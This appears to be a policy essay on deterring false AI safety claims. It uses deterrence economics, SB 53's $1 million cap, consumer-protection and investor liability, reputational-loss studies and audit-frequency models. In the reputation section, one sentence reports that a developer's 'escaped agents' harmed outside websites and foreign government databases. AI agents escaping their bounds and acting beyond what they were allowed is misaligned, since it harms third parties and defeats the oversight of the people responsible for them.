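However, the harm from a false safety claim is even harder to estimate than the gain. If the skipped test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million and the fine, H/p, is about $667 million, far more than enough to deter the developer. But nobody knows that probability. An official who put it at one in a million would calculate a harm of $1 million and a fine of under $7 million, which would not deter the developer. The advantage that Polinsky and Shavell found for harm-based penalties in 1993 depends on courts estimating the harm roughly correctly, and here reasonable people could differ by a factor of 100.

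It seems better to base the penalty on the gain from the false claim and add a generous margin. Craswell notes that a penalty above the necessary minimum does no damage if people can be sure of avoiding it by obeying the law. A developer that can clearly show from its logs that it ran a test has little to fear from a $300 million fine for lying about it. A large margin is riskier where an honest developer could wrongly be found to have lied.

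The law should penalise the false statement itself, as SB 53 does, rather than apply only after a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell describe a storage tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state could fine the owner $10 million after a rupture, or $1 million for using the tank. The expected fine is the same, but more owners can afford $1 million. The difference is much greater for catastrophic risks from AI, because a developer might be unable to pay for even a small fraction of the damage.

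Friedman, restating an argument from 1981, adds that preventing offences costs money. Suppose a thief takes a television that is worth $500 to its owner and $400 to the thief. The theft wastes $100, but if the extra police, courts and prisons needed to prevent it cost $200, society is better off letting it happen. An offence is worth preventing only if the loss to society exceeds the cost of prevention. A lie that does society no good may therefore still not be worth pursuing. If a developer reported that an evaluation was on time when it was three days late, a months-long audit to discover this would probably cost more than the lie did.

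Tougher penalties can also save money. In Friedman's numerical example, raising the expected punishment from $1,000 to $1,100 cuts offences from 100 a year to 50. Each offender costs slightly more to catch and punish, but the total cost falls from $50,000 to $27,500 because there are fewer offenders. A fine large enough to stop AI developers from lying would likewise leave few cases to prosecute, but the saving would be smaller because auditors would still have to check honest claims.

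### Why rare audits and huge fines look cheapest

Many combinations of p and F deter equally well. Suppose an audit costs $1 million (an invented figure), d is still 0.3 and s is still 0.5.

| Share of claims audited (a) | Punishment probability (p) | Penalty needed | Audit cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | $133 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0.015 | $1.33 billion | $100,000 |
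| 1 in 100 | 0.0015 | $13.3 billion | $10,000 |

A lie costs a risk-neutral developer $20 million on average in every row, so it is indifferent between them. But the regulator spends 99% less on audits in the last row than in the first. Raising the fine uses almost none of society's resources, because a fine only moves money from the developer to the state, whereas an audit takes skilled people's time.

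Polinsky and Shavell give the general proof in their 2005 survey. If a fine is less than everything the offender owns, the state can raise it and cut enforcement spending so that p × F stays the same. Everyone behaves as before and the state saves money, so the original policy cannot have been the best one.

Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them. Police and courts cost money, so governments faced constant political pressure to spend less on them and make up for it with harsher punishments. But modern states don't confiscate everything a person owns for double parking, and economists have spent decades working out what the proof leaves out.

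### What limits the fine

The most obvious limit is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $200 million would treat a $1.33 billion fine as a $200 million one, since either would bankrupt it. To deter it from telling a lie worth $20 million, the regulator needs p to be at least 20/200, or 0.1. With d and s unchanged, the regulator would have to audit at least two-thirds of the start-up's claims.

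Polinsky and Shavell (1984) showed in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that when wealth limits the fine, the state should usually tolerate some offences. If the expected fine equals the harm, cutting enforcement slightly saves money, and the only new offenders will be people who gain almost as much as they harm others. This argument requires some offenders to gain that much. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that if the gain never exceeds the harm, deterring everyone may be best. That condition probably fits false safety claims better.

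They also found that richer offenders should face higher fines than poorer ones. The state can't collect more from people who have nothing left to pay, but it can deter the rich by raising their fines at no extra cost. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) adds that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders. The theory therefore supports fines that grow with the size of the company, but not fines that take everything it has. A legal maximum limits deterrence in the same way as limited wealth, and the largest AI developers would reach it long before they ran out of money.

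Very large fines also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence rather than a larger one. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Similarly, a developer facing a ruinous fine for reporting a late test as on time would have no further reason to avoid inventing the results. It would also have little to lose by deleting logs or misleading the auditor, either of which would lower d. Polinsky and Shavell cite Malik (1990) on how high penalties can lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

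The usual remedy is to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. Small lies can still be unprofitable under such a scale, because they are usually worth less to the developer. At p = 0.15, a fine of about $13 million is enough to deter a lie worth $2 million. Audits of AI developers would also tend to check many claims at once. Polinsky and Shavell show that when the same enforcement effort catches several kinds of offence, only the most harmful ones need the maximum fine. The state has to enforce often enough to control those, and at that rate a moderate fine is enough for the rest.

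Companies may also be risk-averse, meaning that they dislike a gamble more than its average cost would suggest, which makes them easier to deter. Suppose the start-up worth $200 million would mind losing half its wealth as much as it would enjoy doubling it (logarithmic utility). At p = 0.15, a fine of about $103 million would then deter the $20 million lie, compared with $133 million if the start-up were risk-neutral. For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the difference would be negligible.

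Polinsky and Shavell explain that risk aversion can also make the maximum fine undesirable, because even a small chance of ruin makes risk-averse people worse off. But nobody bears that risk if everyone obeys the law and the authorities make no mistakes. A developer can avoid a penalty for lying by telling the truth, so risk aversion would be a weak objection to huge fines if regulators and courts made no mistakes.

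They aren't, and punishing honest developers weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. Let q be the chance that a developer that told the truth will pay the penalty anyway. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty only from q to p, so the condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ B

If q is 0.03, the fine in the running example has to rise from $133 million to $167 million, and an honest developer loses $5 million on average. Stigler likewise argued that criminal convictions of innocent people generally reduce the advantage of being innocent.

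How much this matters depends on the claim. The chance of a mistake should be small if the dispute is about whether a test ran before the release date and the logs have survived, but it could be large if the dispute is about what a promise meant, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fining a developer a billion dollars for interpreting a promise in a way that a court later rejects would mostly lead developers to promise less.

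Becker notes that judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and that eighteenth-century England seldom carried out the death penalty the law provided for less serious crimes. Such reluctance makes s fall as F rises, so a larger fine deters more only if s × F goes up. If a tenfold increase in the fine, from $133 million to $1.33 billion, caused s to drop from 0.5 to 0.05, deterrence would not increase.

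This seems quite likely with AI developers. A judge who is reluctant to impose a billion-dollar fine over one sentence in a system card could decide that the sentence was ambiguous or that the developer wrote it in good faith. An attorney general might settle the case for much less. F has to be what the developer expects to pay in the end, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements dilute deterrence unless the state raises the penalty to compensate. For the richest companies, courts' reluctance probably limits fines more than wealth does.

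### Who gains and who pays inside the company

The formula treats the developer as a single decision-maker that collects B and pays F, but in a real company different people may collect B and pay F. An executive who releases the model ten days early might earn a bonus or a promotion, while the shareholders pay the fine, perhaps years later when the executive has left.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company facing the right fine has good reason to control its staff. It can monitor them, tie their pay to compliance and dismiss those who lie. If its contracts with employees work well, it makes no difference in principle whether the state fines the company or the employee, because the two can shift the cost of the fine between them.

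Contracts deter lying less well when the employee has too little to lose. Suppose an executive will get a $1 million bonus for an on-time launch, and the chance of punishment is again 0.15. The company would have to threaten a loss of about $6.7 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Dismissal may cost the executive less than that, and the company can't take money the executive doesn't have. A larger fine on the company gives it more reason to prevent the lie, but doesn't increase the penalty it can impose on the executive.

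For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell argue that it can be worth threatening individual employees with prison even when their employer could pay any fine. Their example is a firm that cannot stop its staff from rigging bids by threatening to cut their pay or dismiss them. Prison is expensive for society, and they concluded in their 1984 article that the state should use the largest possible fines before adding prison terms. SB 53 penalizes only the developer. An executive, who has only one career, might still fear a scandal more than shareholders do, since they can spread their money over many companies.

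Fines can also discourage companies from looking for their own false claims. Polinsky and Shavell cite Arlen (1994), who emphasised that a company may choose not to monitor its employees if discovering and reporting a violation would make the company liable. An AI developer might similarly avoid checking its old system cards against its test logs. A discount for companies that report themselves would help. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender has a 10% chance of paying a $1,000 fine, so the expected fine is $100. If the state charges $99 to anyone who confesses, offenders will prefer to confess, and the offence becomes only slightly more attractive. In the running example, the equivalent would be a charge of just under $20 million for a developer that corrects its false claim before an auditor finds it.

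Even a company that acts as a single decision-maker may misjudge its chances of being punished. Craswell notes that deterrence depends on the probability of punishment that the firm believes it faces. If the developer thinks that p is 0.05 when it is 0.15, it will expect a $133 million fine to cost it less than $7 million on average, and it will lie. If it thinks that p is 0.5, a $40 million fine is enough to deter it. Developers have little experience to base an estimate on, because SB 53 is so new.

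People may also be slow to notice that enforcement has increased. Polinsky and Shavell consider a delay of at least a year, in which case the extra spending deters few offences at first. They also consider people who cannot tell small probabilities apart and treat any chance below 1% as 1%. Rare audits would deter such people better than the basic model implies. But other people may round a small chance down to zero, and no fine would deter them. If the regulator audits one claim in 100, p in the running example is 0.0015, and whether a $13.3 billion fine works depends almost entirely on whether the executives round that chance up to 1% or down to zero.

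## Are capped fines large enough for firms with tens of billions in revenue?

A fine would have to be about $133 million to deter the developer in the running example, but California can charge at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The lie is worth $20 million, so the developer would come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million. It may also face penalties under consumer protection law, investor lawsuits and a loss of customers, none of which SB 53 limits. Those could total far more than $133 million or almost nothing, depending on how courts count violations and how much customers and investors care that the developer never ran the safety test.

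### The cap in minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, or $1 million every 13 minutes.

SB 53's penalties start to apply at $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 17 and a half hours, and that fine would be 0.2% of its annual revenue. For larger firms, the capped fine is an even smaller share. A fine of 0.2% of revenue for the developer in the running example would be $120 million, which happens to be close to the amount that would deter it.

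The cap has also shrunk quickly relative to revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $1.4 billion. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in the last days of that quarter, when the $1 million cap equalled about 95 minutes of the company's revenue. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the Act's main definitions every year, including that of a large frontier developer, but did not ask it to review the penalty.

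### Comparing the fine with the gain

A fine that is tiny next to a developer's revenue can still be large enough to deter lying, because the developer collects nearly all of that revenue whether it lies or not. Its decision depends mostly on the extra money it would make by lying. If a developer with $60 billion in revenue could gain only $100,000 by reporting a late evaluation as on time, then at p = 0.15 a fine of $667,000 would deter it, and the $1 million cap would be high enough. A company with $600 million in revenue that could gain $20 million from a lie would need to face a $133 million fine, the same as a company a hundred times its size with the same gain.

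Revenue is still a rough guide to the gain from a lie, because releasing a model ten days earlier is usually worth more to a bigger business. In the running example, the gain is one three-thousandth of annual revenue. If the same proportion applied to a developer with $500 million in revenue, it would gain about $167,000, and a fine of $1.1 million would deter it. The $1 million cap would be enough only for developers with revenue of up to $450 million, and the penalty doesn't apply to companies that small. The cap would be slightly too low for the smallest company covered, and deterring the company in the running example would take a fine 133 times as large as the cap.

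The gain from a false safety claim probably isn't a constant share of revenue. A small developer whose survival depends on one launch may gain much more from a lie, relative to its revenue, than a large one with several successful products. But a fixed cap makes sense only if the largest companies gain no more in dollars than companies with a hundredth of their revenue, which would be surprising.

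### Four maximum fines

The table shows what the developer in the running example would pay on average for its $20 million lie under four maximum fines, if a court punished one violation and imposed the maximum.

| Maximum fine | Average cost at p = 0.15 | Average result of lying | Punishment probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $150,000 | $19.85 million profit | Impossible |
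| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | $450,000 | $19.55 million profit | Impossible |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | $1.5 million | $18.5 million profit | Impossible |
| $1.8 billion (3% of turnover, as in the EU) | $270 million | $250 million loss | 1.1% |

A fine smaller than the gain from a lie can't deter it, even if punishment is certain. If fines are capped at $1 million, a regulator could audit every claim and catch every lie, and a lie that earns a firm more than $1 million would still be profitable.

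The $10 million maximum that legislators gave up would not have deterred a lie that large either, but the reduction matters for smaller lies. At p = 0.15, the lower cap deters lies worth up to $150,000, while the higher one would have deterred lies worth up to $1.5 million. That range could include many cases of careless reporting and late evaluations, but probably not skipping a test that would have delayed a major release.

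California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have tied penalties to the cost of the model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. If the same scale applied to false statements, the maximum penalty would reach $133 million only if that computing cost at least $1.3 billion, or about $440 million for a repeat offence.

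A fine of 3% of turnover is more than 13 times what deterrence requires. The running example assumes that the regulator audits every claim, but if it audited only 8% of them, with d and s unchanged, the lie would still be unprofitable. This assumes that the EU law covers the false sentence and that the European Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it may rarely do. Even a tenth of the maximum, $180 million, would be enough at p = 0.15.

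### How many violations is one lie?

SB 53 caps fines per violation, so a court could in principle reach $133 million by punishing 134 violations. If punishment were certain, fines for 20 violations would be enough to deter. The Act doesn't define a violation, and different ways of counting give very different totals for the same conduct.

If the false sentence appears once in one system card, the natural count is one violation. A court might instead count each day the card stays online as a new violation, and the maximum fine would then pass $133 million during the fifth month. If the court counted each reader and 10,000 people had read the card, the maximum would be $10 billion.

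The Act's wording favours a low count of violations. It penalises a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the ban, which suggests counting statements rather than days or readers. But courts must construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes, and a prosecutor could argue that a fine worth minutes of revenue defeats those purposes. A judge who accepted a high count could still limit the total fine, because the amount for each violation has to reflect its severity.

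If a court accepted the Midas Project's allegation about missing risk tiers and counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, or about 40 minutes of its third-quarter revenue.

### Consumer protection law

General consumer protection laws usually set much smaller fines per violation, but courts can count violations in the thousands. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows $2,500 per violation. Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices allows more, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

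| Law | Maximum per violation | Violations needed to deter at p = 0.15 | Violations needed if punishment is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 134 | 20 |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $10,000 | 13,334 | 2,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 53,334 | 8,000 |

Counts of this size are realistic for a mass-market product. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A penalty of that size would be more than twice what is needed to deter the developer in the running example.

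However, courts reach such numbers by counting widely circulated misleading materials. Millions of people might see a chatbot advertised as safe, but far fewer read a system card, and fewer still reach the sentence about a particular test. The developer's potential fines would be much larger if it repeated the claim in its marketing or in contracts with customers. Florida's case is closer to the advertising example. It is mainly about what ChatGPT does to children and vulnerable users, and Florida also challenges assurances such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

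Two features of the Florida case would make it a stronger deterrent to false process claims than a $10,000 maximum fine would be alone. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so a developer that never checked its own system card couldn't avoid a finding of wilfulness by saying it believed the card was accurate. The state is also suing Altman personally, so he might have to pay, not just shareholders.

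The Federal Trade Commission has less power to punish a first offence. It generally can't obtain a fine for a first deceptive statement unless the company broke a specific rule or had formal notice that such conduct was illegal, so a developer's first lie may cost it little in federal fines. In 2021, the Supreme Court also stopped the commission from asking a federal court directly to make deceptive companies repay money, which had been its fastest route. The commission can still order a company not to deceive people again. Each breach of such an order can cost the company more than $50,000, which makes later lies much riskier.

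### Giving up profits and delaying releases

Disgorgement, an order to give up the profits from wrongdoing, avoids the problem of a fixed cap because the amount grows with the gain. On its own, it deters only if punishment is certain, and adding a small fine helps only if punishment is very likely. With disgorgement of a $20 million gain and a $1 million fine, the developer would lose $21 million if punished, so the probability of punishment, p, would have to be at least 95% to deter it. With a $10 million fine, p would have to be at least 67%.

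Florida also asks for treble damages, meaning three times the loss. If a court made the developer in the running example pay three times its gain, it would pay $9 million on average at p = 0.15, and the lie would still be profitable. Treble damages deter lying only when the chance of punishment is at least one in three.

Courts would have to work out how much a developer gained from a false claim before they could take that gain away. The developer would argue that its customers cared about the model's abilities and would have bought it ten days later anyway. The developer might well be right about most customers, and the state would have to establish what would have happened after an honest announcement.

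An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could cost the company far more than any of these fines. The developer in the running example values ten days at $20 million, or $2 million a day. At p = 0.15, a court order delaying its next release by 67 days would be enough to deter the lie. This penalty also grows automatically with the business, since a delay costs a large developer more than a small one. But a judge may hesitate to withhold a product from millions of people over one skipped test. An order to hire outside auditors seems more likely, and it would do more to prevent the developer's next false claim than to make this one unprofitable.

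### Lawsuits by investors

AI developers now have to worry about what they tell investors. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on Nasdaq. The Straits Times cited media reports that the company hoped to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. OpenAI filed for its own public offering on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026).

In the United States, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the offering documents, generally without proving intent to deceive. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a system card, investors usually have to show that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. In both cases they can recover only losses that the misstatement caused, so the size of the claim depends on how far the share price falls.

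Investors misled by a false safety claim could sue for far more than the $1 million cap on fines. If a company sold $100 billion of shares and the price fell by just 0.13% when investors learned the claim was false, they would have lost about $130 million. But investors might not care that the company skipped a test for a danger that never materialised, especially if the model sold well. They would have a much stronger case if the lie concealed a problem that later forced the company to withdraw the model.

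Past accounting fraud cases suggest that most investor lawsuits produce modest payments. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation in the United States from 1978 to 2002. Investors won payments in 231 cases. The median payment was $800,000, but the average was $37.7 million because a few very large settlements, such as Cendant's $2.83 billion, account for most of the money. Regulators fined 47 of the 585 companies, and the median fine was $890,000. Most of these companies were far smaller than today's AI developers, so the same misconduct could cost an AI developer more.

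### What a damaged reputation costs

To estimate what the companies had lost beyond these legal penalties, Karpoff and colleagues measured how far each share price moved, relative to the market, on the days news of the misconduct came out, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. For the 384 companies with enough data, the average loss was 38% of market value.

Part of that loss corrected share prices that false accounts had inflated, and which would have fallen once investors saw the true figures even if nobody had punished the companies. Karpoff and colleagues estimated from companies' later asset write-offs that this correction made up about 25% of the total loss. Fines and settlements made up another 9%. The researchers called the remaining two-thirds lost reputation, which includes lower expected sales, higher borrowing costs and the time managers spend on the investigation.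 This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation.

These figures make legal fines look like a small part of deterrence, but the method has weaknesses. The reputational loss is calculated by subtracting the other estimated losses from the total, so it includes any errors in those estimates. The news also came out gradually, often over years, and investors may have learned other bad news about the company on the same days.

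Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided the second problem by studying the United Kingdom. From 2001 to early 2011, British regulators normally announced a case and its penalty together, after the case was finished. The researchers started with 341 announcements and dropped cases about individuals and unlisted companies. They then removed cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or something else had affected the share price, which left 40.

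Share prices fell by an average of 1.68% over the three days around the announcement. After subtracting fines and compensation, Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at 1.41% of market value. The loss depended on who was harmed. In the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, the reputational loss averaged 2.31%. In the 14 cases where the victims were third parties, as with poor controls on money laundering, the shares did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be chance. The size of the fines doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since fines were on average a larger share of market value in the third-party cases. Armour and colleagues note that earlier American studies had found the same pattern.

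Customers who learn that a company cheated other customers worry that they will be next, so they leave or demand better terms. If the victims are people who don't do business with the company, its customers have no such reason to do either.

A false claim about catastrophic risk could fall into either group. The people who would suffer from an AI-assisted biological attack are mostly strangers to the developer. But a company that bought the model partly because of the developer's safety claims has been deceived, and may wonder what else the developer has lied about. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled both its customers and the public about its safeguards, while the victims of its escaped agents included outside websites and foreign government databases. Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses at companies that depend more on informal trust, and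 AI buyers can probably check less for themselves than buyers in almost any other business.

This difference matters a lot for deterrence. A lie can harm a developer's reputation once someone exposes it, even if no court punishes it, so the probability of reputational harm in the running example is a × d = 0.3. With a $1 million fine, a reputational loss of about $66 million would be enough to make the lie unprofitable. That is less than 0.005% of the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If the developer lost 2.31% of its value, as British companies did when they wronged customers or investors, the loss would be about $35 billion and the average cost of lying would be about $10 billion. If it lost no value, the average cost would be $150,000, from the fine alone.

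Neither a 2.31% loss nor zero loss is a good forecast. The largest company in the British sample was worth about £108 billion, and Armour and colleagues found some evidence that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value, so 2.31% is probably too high for a developer worth $1.5 trillion. The finding of no loss in third-party cases is also uncertain. It rests on only 14 cases with widely varying results, which are consistent with a true average loss of more than 1%. Even a 0.01% loss would deter the developer, but no study of this size could detect it.

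Reputation can't replace audits, however. If nobody can discover that the developer never ran the test, customers can't punish it for lying. And if outsiders do discover lies but customers don't care, legal penalties have to provide more of the deterrence. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties when the victims are third parties. SB 53's penalties are very low for a law meant mainly to protect third parties.

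### Should fines grow with revenue?

A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, and regulators can calculate it from published accounts without estimating what a lie was worth. Profit would be a much worse base, because a company making a loss would be fined nothing. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss in the third quarter even without such charges.

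If fines are a percentage of revenue, the same false sentence could cost one developer $15 million and another $1.8 billion. That is arguably unfair if a fine is meant to express how wrong the conduct was. If it is meant to deter, the larger company should pay more only because it gains more, and its gain may not be in proportion to its revenue. A conglomerate with $400 billion in annual revenue, mostly from advertising, would face a 3% fine of $12 billion, even if its AI division were no larger than a rival that would pay a tenth as much. The law could count only revenue from AI, but the conglomerate might then shift revenue between subsidiaries. SB 1047 avoids this problem because its fines are based on what the company spent on the model.

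American courts can also strike down a fine that is grossly disproportionate to the offence, under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. A billion-dollar penalty for one false statement would invite such a challenge, particularly if the statement was about a test the firm had skipped and that test would have found no problems.

Over-deterrence is a more serious objection. Suppose again that an honest developer has a 3% chance of being fined by mistake. With a fine of $1.8 billion, each honest claim would cost it $54 million on average, more than the lie in the running example is worth. The developer would do better to publish as little as the law allows and word it vaguely. Readers would then learn less about its safety work than they do now, although SB 53 is meant to tell them more.

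In the running example, a much lower percentage, 0.3% of revenue, would be enough. The fine would be $180 million, which would deter the $20 million lie even with a 3% chance of punishing the innocent. An honest developer would pay about $5 million per claim on average. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 million, only slightly above what SB 53 allows today. So California could make the penalty large enough for the biggest companies while barely changing it for the smallest ones the law covers.

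The argument for a higher maximum is that some lies are worth far more. If ten days' head start in a close race were worth $200 million instead of $20 million, the fine at p = 0.15 would have to be $1.3 billion, or 2.2% of the developer's revenue. A 3% maximum would allow that fine, but courts would need clear instructions to reserve the maximum for such cases and set most fines at a small fraction of it.

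## How often must claims be audited when each audit is costly?

In the running example, an auditor examines the developer's claim every year. That would be expensive, and SB 53 doesn't require it. A regulator that could impose the EU's maximum fine of $1.8 billion would need to audit only about 7% of such claims to make lying unprofitable. This result comes from a branch of economics that began by trying to explain why ordinary loans take the form they do.

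### A lender who cannot see the borrower's income

Suppose a lender finances a business whose income only the owner can see unless the lender pays for an audit. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked what contract would suit both sides. Economists call this a model of costly state verification, where the "state" is the hidden fact.

The owner must owe the same payment, say $110, for every income that the lender doesn't audit. If the contract instead required $120 from an owner who earned $200 and $110 from one who earned $150, and the lender audited neither, the owner who earned $200 would report $150 and keep the extra $10.

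An owner who earned only $60 can't pay $110, so the contract has to allow a smaller payment. But if a report of low income were enough to get the reduction, every owner would report a low income. The lender must therefore audit anyone who asks to pay less. An owner who can afford the $110 then has no reason to ask, because the audit would reveal the true income.

Townsend proved, under some further assumptions, that the best contract requires an audit only when income falls below a threshold. This contract is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy and is audited. A profit-sharing contract requires more audits, because the payment depends on income in good years too.

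Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, also found that a standard debt contract is the best one that gives the borrower no reason to lie. Under this contract, the lender takes everything a bankrupt borrower has. This lets the lender accept a lower fixed repayment, so fewer borrowers go bankrupt and the lender pays for fewer audits. Some audits remain, however, and Gale and Hellwig showed that when costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would if lenders could see their income.

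### From bankruptcy to safety claims

Without an audit, only the AI developer knows whether it followed the procedure it promised. The regulator should audit claims of compliance, because those are the reports that favour the developer. If a developer admits it skipped the procedure, an audit would only confirm the admission.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) applied this reasoning to law enforcement. As in Polinsky and Shavell's example of a discount for confessing, offenders will confess if confessing costs them no more than keeping quiet does on average. The authority then doesn't have to pay to examine them.

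SB 53 doesn't follow this principle. Admitting to a skipped test could cost a developer $1 million, whereas lying about it would cost $300,000 on average at p = 0.15, counting the penalties for both the skipped test and the lie. Even a developer with nothing else to gain from lying would do better to lie. To encourage developers to confess, the state would have to lower the fine for an admitted skipped test below $300,000 or punish lies more often.

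An important difference from lending is the number of audits required. Most borrowers repay, so a lender can audit every bankruptcy and still audit few borrowers. But nearly every developer will say that it complied, so a regulator that audited every favourable report would audit almost all developers.

Townsend's model also treats a borrower's low income as bad luck, whereas a developer chooses to skip a test, so audits have to discourage skipping the test as well as lying about it. Townsend also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. The probabilities d and s allow for audits that miss a lie or lead to no penalty, but a developer could make d much lower by trying to deceive its auditors.

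The most important assumption is that the regulator carries out the audits it announced. If the contract works, nobody lies and every audit confirms what the borrower said, so once the lender has received a report, it would rather save the money. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* therefore describe Townsend's contract as inefficient after the fact, although it was the best one to sign. If borrowers expect the lender to cancel the audits, they will start lying. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) mentions the "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty leads to fewer audits and leaves the rate of violations unchanged because the auditor can't commit to auditing.

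### Auditing a fraction of the claims

Townsend found a flaw in his own contract. Suppose the business earns either a high or a low income, and the lender audits every report of a low one. A high earner who lies is certain to lose everything, which is much worse than repaying the loan. This threat is stronger than necessary, so the lender could audit slightly fewer low reports and high earners would still tell the truth. Townsend called this a major criticism of contracts in which audits are certain, and observed that bank examiners and the US tax authority already chose some of their audits at random.

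Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the most efficient scheme for collecting a payment from a person of unknown wealth. The collector audits at random but is more likely to audit people who report less wealth, because they are asking to pay less.

The threat is also stronger than necessary in the running example if the fine is $1.8 billion. With an audit of every claim, the developer would pay $270 million on average for a lie worth $20 million. The regulator can reduce the audit probability until the two are equal. Lying doesn't pay as long as

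a × d × s × F ≥ B, or equivalently a ≥ B/(d × s × F)

With the numbers from the example, a must be at least 20/(0.3 × 0.5 × 1,800), or 7.4%.

A risk-neutral developer responds to a 7.4% chance of an audit as it would to a certain audit with a fine of $133 million. This holds only if the developer can't predict which claims the auditor will choose. If it knew that this year's audit would cover only cybersecurity tests, it could safely lie about the biological ones. The regulator should therefore announce the audit rate early and draw the sample of claims after the developer has published them.

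Auditing exactly 7.4% of claims would be unwise, because the regulator doesn't know B precisely. If the lie were worth $25 million, audits at that rate would not deter it. A rate of 10% would deter lies worth up to $27 million.

Developers that admit to a small lapse still need some auditing, because they may be hiding a larger one. Suppose developers paid $20 million for admitting that they never ran a test and $2 million for admitting that they ran it late. A developer that skipped the test could save $18 million by reporting it as late. To deter this with a $1.8 billion fine, the regulator would have to audit about 6.7% of the developers that reported a late test, and none of those that admitted skipping one. Kaplow and Shavell proved the general rule that the chance of an examination should be highest for people who report no violation and fall to zero for those who confess to the most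 serious one.

Illinois has instead made audits certain. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting in January 2028 at the earliest, to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York legislators passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act but quietly removed it after months of negotiations.

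An annual audit needn't cover every claim a company makes. An auditor who finds 100 process claims in a developer's documents could check a random sample. If the fine were $1.8 billion, checking eight claims would be enough to deter the $20 million lie. Illinois's fines are too small to deter it, however many claims the auditor checks.

Elsewhere in the United States, audits depend mostly on what developers volunteer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic's roughly annual reviews check whether it followed its procedures, which is enough to verify claims about process, but they don't check whether the procedures worked. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind,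 Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise without committing to an independent audit.

### The minimum fine

For a $1 million fine, however, the formula requires an audit probability of 20/0.15, or about 133, and a probability can't exceed 1.

| Fine | Smallest share of claims the regulator must audit |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible |
| $100 million | Impossible |
| $133 million | 100% |
| $180 million | 74% |
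| $500 million | 27% |
| $1.8 billion | 7.4% |

Audits and fines can replace each other only when the fine is at least B/(d × s), which is $133 million here. Above that amount, a regulator that doubles the fine can halve the number of audits. More frequent audits can't make up for a fine below $133 million.

Better audits might deter false claims, provided that the fine is larger than the gain. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats the depth of an audit as a choice in its model of an auditor who checks whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models. A deeper audit costs more but is more likely to detect a violation. If deeper audits doubled d, the chance that an audit detects a false claim, to 0.6 in the running example, a $100 million fine would be large enough if the regulator audited two-thirds of claims.

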